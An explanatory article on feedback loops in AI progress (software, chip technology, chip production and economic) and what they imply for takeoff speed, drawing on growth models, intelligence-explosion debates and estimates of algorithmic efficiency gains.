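# Software, hardware and economic feedback loops in AI progress, and what they imply for takeoff speed

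## What are the feedback loops, and what is meant by takeoff speed?

Feedback loops in artificial intelligence (AI) arise when AI systems help produce the inputs to better AI systems. For example, a language model might write code for its developer's research team, or its sales might pay for the chips on which a larger model will run. Weak loops add a little to the pace of progress that people and investment would have set anyway. A strong enough loop could make AI progress speed up with no further increase in human effort. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, years of progress would fit into months. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from a stated level of capability or impact to a much higher one.

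### What goes into an AI system

A large AI model is a set of billions of numbers, which computers adjust step by step until the model does well on its training data. How capable the model becomes depends on computing power and on software, which here includes algorithms, code, data and training methods. Computing power comes from specialised chips, and a developer can get more of it by buying more chips or ones that do more arithmetic per dollar. The people who invent the software and design the chips have to be paid.

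Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, combines these quantities in a single product:

effective compute = S × H × dollars spent on the training run

S is software quality, and H is hardware quality, which Davidson measures in FLOP per dollar (a FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic). H times the dollars spent gives the training compute, T. Multiplying T by S gives the effective compute, which accounts for better methods getting more out of each operation. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A developer who doubles software quality, hardware quality and spending has eight times the effective compute, and with it a more capable model (capability is C). As Davidson grants, the formula is a simplification. It has no separate term for data, and it assumes that new algorithms only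 reduce the amount of computing needed. It therefore leaves out ideas that make possible what no amount of computing with 2020 methods could have achieved.

AI developers use computing in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produces the released model. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, most of which never reach a product. Inference compute runs finished models, either to answer customers or to do the company's own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI put only 10% of its 2024 research compute into final training runs and 90% into experiments. A chip that is busy with one of these jobs is not available for the others, so a company that wants to run a million AI researchers must find enough computing for both the researchers and their experiments.

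### Once round each loop

The first feedback loop is in software, and it can run without any additional chips. For example, an AI system might find a training method that reaches the same capability with half the computing. Its developer's existing chips could then do the work of twice as many. The developer could use them to train a better model, then set copies of that model to work on research in the hope that they find the next improvement sooner.

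In the chip technology loop, AI does the semiconductor industry's research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Suppose a model improves a processor design so that the same factory turns out chips that do a third more operations per second. This raises H without a new factory. Developers then train the next model on those chips, and that model is better at designing chips.

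The chip production loop increases the number of chips, whether or not their quality improves. In its full form, robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the factories, and AI systems trained on the extra chips design better robots. If AI only helped human engineers finish factories and data centres sooner, the loop would still operate, but more weakly.

In the economic loop, more capable AI earns more money, which buys training compute, which makes AI more capable still, even if AI does no research itself. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from a careers-advice organisation, gives the example of a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20, so its owner will want more chips. According to the overview, computing power at leading AI companies is growing three to four times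 a year and their revenues four to five times, as one would expect if the loop were working. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop can operate inside a single firm, whose better models bring in revenue that buys more chips and data, without an economy-wide boom. They regard this as plainly happening already.

### How long each turn takes, and which loop comes first

A loop can't run faster than its slowest necessary step. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, gives rough estimates of the delays in the software and chip loops. It does not treat the economic loop separately, so that loop's row in the table is inferred from how the loop works.

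| Loop | Work that AI must take over | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a leading model; as little as days for some changes to a finished one |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chip makers and their suppliers | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print a stock of chips |
| Chip production | All labour, physical work included, for building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory |
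| Economic | None in particular; AI has only to earn money | The time to earn or raise the money and then to get the chips |

These are averages over mixed activities. A factory can often start printing a new chip design immediately, but an improvement by ASML requires building and installing new machines. Some software research is slow because it needs data from physical experiments. Forethought does not expect these slower activities to hold back a whole loop. It argues that AI will take over the fast parts first, that these account for most of the progress, and that better AI will then shorten the remaining delays. This is reasonable, but it is a guess about how an industry would reorganise itself.

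The expected order of automation is software, then chip technology, then chip production. AI companies can observe their own researchers at work and generate the data needed to imitate them, and software's quick turnaround gives them a reason to automate it first. Chip research is also mostly desk work, but the tasks are more varied, and much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice at companies that do not train AI models. Testing an idea also often requires a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it requires capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly by the standards of AI. The economic feedback loop is not part of this sequence, since it began as soon as AI products sold.

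From this order Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill derive three types of intelligence explosion:

- A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop. It could start most suddenly.
- An AI-technology intelligence explosion needs software and chip technology together, but no automation of physical work.
- A full-stack intelligence explosion needs software, chip technology and chip production, and would start least suddenly.

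The types are cumulative because the earlier loops keep running when later ones start. Even if AI learned to do software research and chip research on the same day, the software loop could complete several cycles before the first new chips left the factory. Under this classification, an intelligence explosion remains possible even if better software alone cannot sustain an acceleration, though people often argue otherwise. The loops through chips might still produce one, later and from a slower start. In one of the paper's scenarios, software progress raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further acceleration has to wait for chips and factories. The types also differ in who would control the process, from the owners of existing chips to much of the world's industry.

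### From Good's argument to "foom"

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before the technology existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

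"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises imply a better designer at each step, but not how large the steps are or how long each one takes. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, the machines could keep improving, but more and more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection, and add that the loop may run short of some input that AI cannot supply.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed on a blog. Their posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement by an AI. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull far ahead of everything else in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both sides' predictions. He argued in the post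 *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008) that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or explode once turned on itself, and that progress at a steady human pace would require an improbably exact balance between the two.

Hanson wrote that tools have always helped to make better tools, and that now and then a set of them improves together unusually fast. Such bursts usually run out quickly, he argued, and no more than three in all of history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He used the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people to build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. This was close to an ideal case of tools improving tools, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became dominant. Hanson's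 explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work, and that this separated Engelbart's team from the evolution of human brains. Engelbart's failure is fair evidence against small groups with good tools. It is weaker evidence about a system that could do the research itself, because Engelbart's tools never replaced the people who used them.

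### What "takeoff speed" measures

Much of the later disagreement comes from people measuring different periods. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and calls it "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days. Forethought now considers a takeoff that fast very unlikely, if only because training a new model takes about three months.

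In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve rapid growth. Christiano wanted the definition to capture whether the world would already be in upheaval before the most powerful systems arrived. He thought it would be, because a cruder version of a technology is usually easier to build and has nearly as much effect. He thought the best counter-argument was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees, where a modest biological difference produced an enormous difference in power. He still found it weak, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will select their systems for usefulness at every stage.

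Kokotajlo, in a study for the research group AI Impacts, searched economic history for breaks of this kind, using the same ratio of one to four. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, looks like one, though the records are sparse. The three centuries after 1300 come close. Output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the preceding 1,200 years, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, so the period does not strictly qualify.

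Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines takeoff speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, and "automate" requires enough computing power to run all the AI copies needed. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, because about half of the $100 trillion total goes to human labour and AI could do a fifth of that work. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, and by 50% the transformation would be well under way. He avoided defining takeoff by growth rates because AI could become vastly more capable while other bottlenecks kept the effect on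 output small or late. The choice of interval matters even within this report, because Davidson's best guess is about three years from 20% to 100%, but less than one year from 100% to superintelligence.

Other authors express takeoff speed as the number of years of progress compressed into one. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automating AI research would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of progress in a few years, but this is a much broader claim because it covers technology generally, not just AI models.

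These measures can give different results for the same events. If AI research became three times as fast while regulation and a shortage of factories held economic growth at its usual rate, takeoff would be well advanced by the compression measure but would not have begun by Christiano's. People also tend to prefer the measure that fits the loop they think matters most. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. One, largely from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, focuses on the software loop and expects an explosion lasting three to twelve months. The other, largely economists, focuses on chips and robots and expects a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years.

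### Four meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI), a phrase Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s, now dominates public discussion, but it is also the term with the least settled meaning. A note from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes its current uses. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. By that standard RSI already exists, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would qualify. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark use it to mean full automation, in which a technology improves itself without human involvement. The definition matters for interpreting a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude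 models, reported in Der Spiegel (2026), that RSI systems had not yet been achieved but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". The statement refers to something like full automation, since it would be false to say that feedback of any kind had not yet been achieved.

In the remaining, mathematical sense, growth becomes infinite in finite time. If capability first doubles in twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Nothing physical can become infinite, so this describes an equation and, at most, a period of real history before growth reaches some limit. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in this sense, which is stricter than the usual one of years of progress packed into months, and complain that people confuse it with RSI.

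The distinction between these meanings matters because none of the weaker ones guarantees the stronger. AI could take over every research job at a company and still make slower progress each year, if good ideas became scarce fast enough. Progress could also accelerate while people still did part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore drop RSI as a technical term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", or whether the growth rate of AI capability would keep rising with human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed.

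## When does a feedback loop speed progress up rather than fade out?

Once AI does research on AI, better AI adds to the research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort to find than the last. Progress accelerates only if the first effect outweighs the second. Most models of takeoff express this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why countries that employed ever more researchers did not grow ever faster.

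### The growth equation

For AI software, Jones's equation reads:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is how fast software quality, S, improves. E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The equation omits a constant that only sets the units.

The exponent λ allows for crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many make it only ten times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β allows for good ideas running out. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by S:

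growth rate of S = E^λ / S^β

If a team's size stays constant, the percentage by which it improves software each year falls as S rises when β is above zero, and stays the same when β is zero.

As long as people do the research, E comes from outside the loop, since it depends on budgets and hiring. Take λ = 1 and β = 2/3. A company that never enlarges its research staff will find that each doubling of S takes 1.59 times as long as the one before. To keep up a steady pace, it has to expand its effort by 59% for every doubling of S. In general, one doubling of effort pays for r doublings of software at a steady pace, where r = λ/β. (The definition of r refers to cumulative effort, but when effort grows steadily, its cumulative total doubles as often as its yearly amount.)

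### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and two colleagues later measured β in several industries and in the United States economy as a whole, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could employ, then compared the growth in that number with the resulting progress. If research effort keeps rising while the technology advances at the same rate, each researcher must be contributing less. With λ set to 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology advances.

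The best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, β is only 0.2 for chips, against 3.1 for the whole economy, because chips improved so much over the same four decades. Research effort doubled a little over four times, while chip density doubled more than twenty times. Each doubling of density therefore required only about 15% more researchers than the one before. In the economy as a whole, research effort also grew by several per cent a year, but productivity rose by less than 2% a year. At β = 3.1, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research effort as the one before.

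Chip progress did not become explosive despite a low β, because engineers rather than chips did the research. The number of engineers grew by about 7% a year, which, with an r of 5, produced growth in chip density of about 35% a year. Comparing β across fields is also risky, because its value depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring progress by the square of chip density would halve β, even though the research itself would be the same. Whether a feedback loop speeds progress up depends on how β compares with the amount of new research effort that each improvement supplies.

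### What changes when AI does the research

Suppose that AI takes over all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so E grows in proportion to S. Putting S in the place of E gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software now supplies one doubling of research effort. Whether this is enough depends on r:

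- If r is above 1, holding the pace takes less than a doubling of effort. The surplus speeds research up, and the growth rate rises.
- If r is exactly 1, supply and requirement match, and growth continues at a constant rate.
- If r is below 1, holding the pace takes more than a doubling. Progress continues but slows.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same test in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and add that progress keeps accelerating only while r stays above 1.

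In this model, a better S increases the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since developers could also make the researchers more intelligent. But the model also overestimates progress in one respect, because it treats labour as the only input to research. An AI workforce that doubles on a fixed stock of chips gets no additional computing for its experiments.

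The table works through four cases, in each of which the first doubling of software after automation takes 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 20 months | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 28 months | 41 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45 months | Never |
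| 1 | 1.43 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 years | Never |

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, this factor is about 0.794, so the doublings take 4.5 months, then 3.6, then 2.8, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 / (1 − 0.794), or about 22 months, in total.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1/3, r is still 1.5, but the total is 41 months. In both cases, holding the pace takes 59% more effort per doubling and the loop supplies 100% more, but when λ is 0.5, crowding wastes much of the surplus. So r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down, while λ − β determines how quickly that happens. This is easy to overlook because most published estimates are of r alone.

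Steady growth requires r to be exactly 1, so Yudkowsky's argument that a process applied to itself should either flatline or explode seems partly right. But when r is near 1, growth departs from the steady path slowly. With λ = 1 and r = 1.05, ten doublings take 39 months instead of 45, which would be hard to tell from steady progress. When r is below 1, S keeps rising without limit, though ever more slowly, rather than flatlining.

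The last row of the table is also a counterexample to Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Every machine in that row does all the research and builds a better successor, as his argument requires, but the tenth doubling still takes more than five years.

A feedback loop that fades out can still begin with a burst of fast progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips of a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. This jump in E happens once, at automation, and does not depend on the feedback that follows. If the jump made research ten times as fast in the case with r = 0.7, the pace would decline from then on, but software would improve about 200-fold before the pace returned to its pre-automation level. An outside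 observer might well call that an intelligence explosion, even though the loop never sustained itself.

### Elasticities and the reproduction number

Jones's equation keeps β and λ constant, and the automated version assumes that twice the software always means twice the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop these assumptions and work with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. In their basic model, S affects its own rate of improvement by two routes. In the self-loop, past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the core loop, better software makes AI more capable (C), and more capable AI speeds up research. The strength of the core loop is the elasticity of C with respect to S, multiplied by the elasticity of software progress with respect to C. Acceleration sustains itself if

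self-loop + core loop > 1

In Jones's equation the self-loop is 1 − β, and under full automation the core loop is λ, so the sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, the total is 1.33. But if a 1% improvement in software makes AI only 0.5% more useful for research, the core loop is 0.5 and the total is 0.83, so progress slows down even though λ/β is still 1.5. An estimate of r from a period when humans did the research can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure how much better software makes AI more useful for research.

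The elasticities may also change over time. The total might exceed 1 for a few years, then fall below 1 as some other input becomes scarce. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Software efficiency could also keep accelerating while capability does not, for instance if models are approaching a limit on what they can do.

A third version of the condition resembles the arithmetic of epidemics, in which an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research:

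R = (gain in research productivity from better AI × share of the gain that gets through) / rate at which progress becomes harder

The share that gets through is the fraction of the gain that remains after the whole process of developing the next model. It falls when AI-written code fails its tests or when results pile up waiting for human review. It need not be low when people take part, as long as they check and integrate the AI's work efficiently. When R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and when R is below 1, the effect fades. In Jones's equation under full automation, R is the same as r.

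We can't tell from the pace of progress alone whether a feedback loop sustains itself. More staff or chips can speed up progress without changing R, because they bring forward both the new improvements and the harder problems. And when R is just above 1, the loop sustains itself but growth is too gradual to notice. However much research is going on, the effect of an improvement can grow by a factor of at most R per development cycle. With R = 1.5 and a three-month cycle, that is at most 50% every three months. Only a shorter cycle or a higher R can raise this limit.

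Burtsev extends the calculation to companies that learn from one another. If an improvement worth one unit at either of two companies leads to a further 0.7 units there and 0.4 at its rival, each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.1. Anyone who measured the loop inside only one company would wrongly conclude that it was fading. The paper gives illustrations but no measured values, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

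### Which equations really explode?

The infinite growth after 22 months depends on the form of the equation as well as the numbers in it. Ord considers a more general form, in which S improves at a speed f(S), where f can be any positive function. The time S takes to go from its present level to infinity is then the integral of 1/f(S) over that range. If the integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date before which S passes every finite level. Ord calls this singular growth. In Jones's equation, f(S) is a power of S, so the integral is finite whenever the exponent is above 1. Any faster-than-exponential growth in that equation is therefore singular.

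With some functions, the growth rate keeps rising for ever but S is finite at every date. If f(S) is S × log S, for example, growth is doubly exponential, which means that the logarithm of S grows exponentially. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose slightly as colleagues were added, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Ord concedes that only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential and singular growth, and that a little crowding or a slight shortage of ideas would push a process out of that range.

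The range becomes much wider when the model treats the loop as a series of steps. An improvement helps research only after someone has built it into a working system, and Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of trips fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so singular growth is impossible however large the improvements are. For example, when f(S) is the square of S, the continuous equation has a vertical asymptote, but the version with equal steps grows only doubly exponentially.

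When a feedback loop improves a quantity S in discrete steps, S reaches infinity in finite time (a singularity) only if the trips around the loop shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The gains must also add up without limit, though each can be tiny. Ord compares two loops to show how much more demanding the first requirement is. If the nth trip takes 1/n units of time, there is no singularity even when each trip multiplies S by 2^S. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units, there is a singularity even when it adds only 1/n to S.

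Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, which Ord discusses, meets both requirements. If AI did the work behind Moore's law, each doubling of chip speed would also double the speed of the researchers and halve the time to the next doubling. With a first doubling of two years, chip speed would become infinite at the end of year four. Progress speeds up in this model because faster chips shorten each round of the loop. More efficient software can be used to run more researchers, but adding researchers does not shorten a three-month training run.

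In the 22-month example, progress is much slower if software improves continuously in the laboratory but the AI workforce benefits only when a new model arrives every three months. After a year, software has improved nearly sixfold, compared with elevenfold in the continuous version. After 21 months, it has improved about 50-fold, compared with about 19,000-fold in the continuous version, which would reach infinity less than a month later. The stepped version still accelerates with every new model and passes 1,000-fold before month 30. Ord's argument therefore removes the vertical asymptote but leaves progress that most people would find explosive.

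Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after would mean that progress was faster than exponential over that period, but not necessarily that a singularity was coming, because the same pattern fits a curve that stays finite at every future date.

### Why no real process reaches infinity

A minimum generation time is one reason the equations must eventually fail. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation time could fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are quick, such as an AI that rewrites the instructions and tools around its own model in seconds, but on their own they would soon run out of things to improve. If the slower loops reached a minimum time and each pass through the loop still improved S by a fixed percentage, the growth rate would stop rising and S would grow exponentially, at a much higher rate than before.

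Growth would then slow down as S approached some ceiling. Even the best possible algorithm needs a certain amount of arithmetic to solve a problem, and even the best silicon chip can do only so much arithmetic with a given amount of power. A lack of training data might stop progress well before either limit. Jones's equation has no ceiling, because β makes each doubling harder than the last by the same factor but never impossible, so modellers have to add one. Davidson and Houlden do so in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by estimating how far software is from its effective limits. Burtsev makes progress harder as capability nears a frontier. In Burtsev's illustrative scenario, the difficulty has doubled halfway to the frontier and is five times its starting value at 80% of the way. If R began at 3, it would have dropped below 1 by then unless the gains from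 better AI had also grown. A new scientific approach could move the frontier out and restart the acceleration.

Some measures of AI can reach infinity without the AI becoming infinitely capable. If a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, though its accuracy has only reached 100%. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean performing perfectly on the kind of tasks tested, but the system might still be worse than people at other things.

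Takeoff speed depends more on how far software is from its ceiling than on the fact that it can't improve infinitely. In the continuous 22-month example, the first ten doublings take 20 months and all the rest fit into the last two. A ceiling at 1,000 times today's software would therefore cut off only the last two months, but one at eight times would end the process after three doublings, in month 11, when progress was only about twice as fast as at the start.

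## How fast is AI software improving, and where do the gains come from?

A new AI model usually uses both more training compute and better methods than earlier ones, so researchers can't measure the growth of S directly from its results. Instead, they estimate how much of the gain in capability the extra compute explains and attribute the rest to software.

Suppose one developer trains a model in 2024 with 10^25 FLOP, and another trains one in 2025 that gets the same test scores with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The second developer used a fifth as much compute, so S grew fivefold in a year.

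Real pairs like this are scarce because many companies keep their training compute secret, and most tests stop being useful within a year or two, once every new model gets nearly full marks. The remainder is usually called "algorithmic progress", which is misleading because it also includes better data and any error in measuring compute or capability.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To get round the short life of tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many of them into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) follows an S-shaped curve:

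score = logistic(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. The logistic function keeps scores between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the values of C, D and α that best fit them. They left release dates and training compute out of the calculation so they could later compare the results with both.

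The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an easy common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts similar WinoGrande scores for them, 83% and 93%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a steepness of 3, they would score 4% and 50%. Two models that took different tests can still be compared, as long as other models took both tests.

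A single capability score doesn't show which kinds of task a model is best at. Claude models do better than expected from their C on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Developers might also train their models for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies publish results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models scored as 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier and could easily be chance. This suggests that developers don't favour the benchmarks they report by much, but benchmarks as a group may still be unlike real work.

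The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The rate seems to have roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69, a few months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In simulations, the method used to detect this speed-up gave false positives 38% of the time, so the finding needs support from other evidence, such as the similar speed-up in METR's time horizons in 2024.

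### From capability to software

To separate software from compute, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. In the symbols used here:

C = k × ln(S × T)

They estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, since S is the same throughout each family. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. At that value, if training compute quadruples in a year, C rises by 0.23 even with no change in software. C at the frontier rose by 0.55, so software accounts for about 0.3. Getting that 0.3 from compute alone would have taken exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six times as much compute, so S grew about sixfold a year.

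Small errors in k greatly change the growth estimate because k appears in an exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and growth of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20x. Each family has only four models, and including statistical error widens the range to 1x to 50x. Other ways of analysing the same capability scores gave central estimates from 2.7x to 20x.

### Why the estimates disagree

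*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual historical baseline. It uses more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well models predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so S grew 2.8-fold a year.

Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10x a year for software progress across all training. It also reports an estimate by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who looked for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute.

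| Estimate | What it measures | Growth of S per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction after pretraining | 2.8x | 1.8x to 5.3x; 1.5x to 64x in a later recalculation |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark performance at the frontier | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher, 2025, as reported by Epoch AI | Compute needed to catch up with an earlier capability | 20x (median measurement 16x) | 2x to 200x |
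| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Some of the spread comes from measuring different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and reason. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses the gain from early reasoning models. Ho and Berg estimate that this gain was equivalent to roughly ten times as much compute on science and mathematics tests. Benchmark scores reflect some of this gain, but companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure the trend well.

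Catching up is also easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A company with no better model to copy also can't get ahead this way. Catch-up estimates therefore help predict how soon rivals will match a new model, but they probably overstate how fast software improves at the frontier, which is the rate that matters for the software loop.

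With few models to compare, chance can also produce absurd numbers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would be a 240-million-fold improvement. The 2024 estimate has a different weakness because it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

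Two simpler comparisons suggest growth in the lower half of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies growth of 2x to 5x a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. There is therefore reasonable support for growth of several-fold a year, but the 10x figure depends heavily on judgement about post-training. Ho contributed to three of the four estimates in the table, so they are not fully independent.

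### Which inventions saved the computing?

If software efficiency improved 10x a year, it should have risen about a million times in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet both are transformers with fairly similar designs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the gains by putting old components back into a modern model.

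They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They changed one component at a time, tried several learning rates, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

| Component | Older version → newer version | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the non-linear step in each layer | GeLU → SwiGLU | 1.17x |
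| Positional encoding, which marks word order | Sinusoidal → rotary | 1.44x |
| Normalisation, which keeps values in a stable range | After each block → before it | 1.87x |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm → RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments during training | Inverse square root or linear decay → cosine | Under 1.05x |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD → AdamW | 1.67x |

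These savings don't multiply together. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back at once, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the "retro" version, while multiplying the separate savings gives 3.55 times. They compare the retro version to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. Removing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

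They then trained transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) of different sizes on the same collection of web text to see whether the savings grow with scale. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. LSTMs were the leading design before the transformer arrived in 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly.

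A tenfold increase in compute reduced the avoidable part of the loss by about 19% for the modern transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The retro transformer improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so the changes since 2017 reduced the compute needed by roughly the same small factor at every size tested.

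Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent gain by calculation, without training any models. Developers have to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. A rule published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 devoted too much compute to model size. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which increases both in equal proportion, corrected this. The mistake reduced efficiency slightly in small training runs and more in large ones. The calculation assumes that developers followed each rule while it was current, but whether they did is uncertain.

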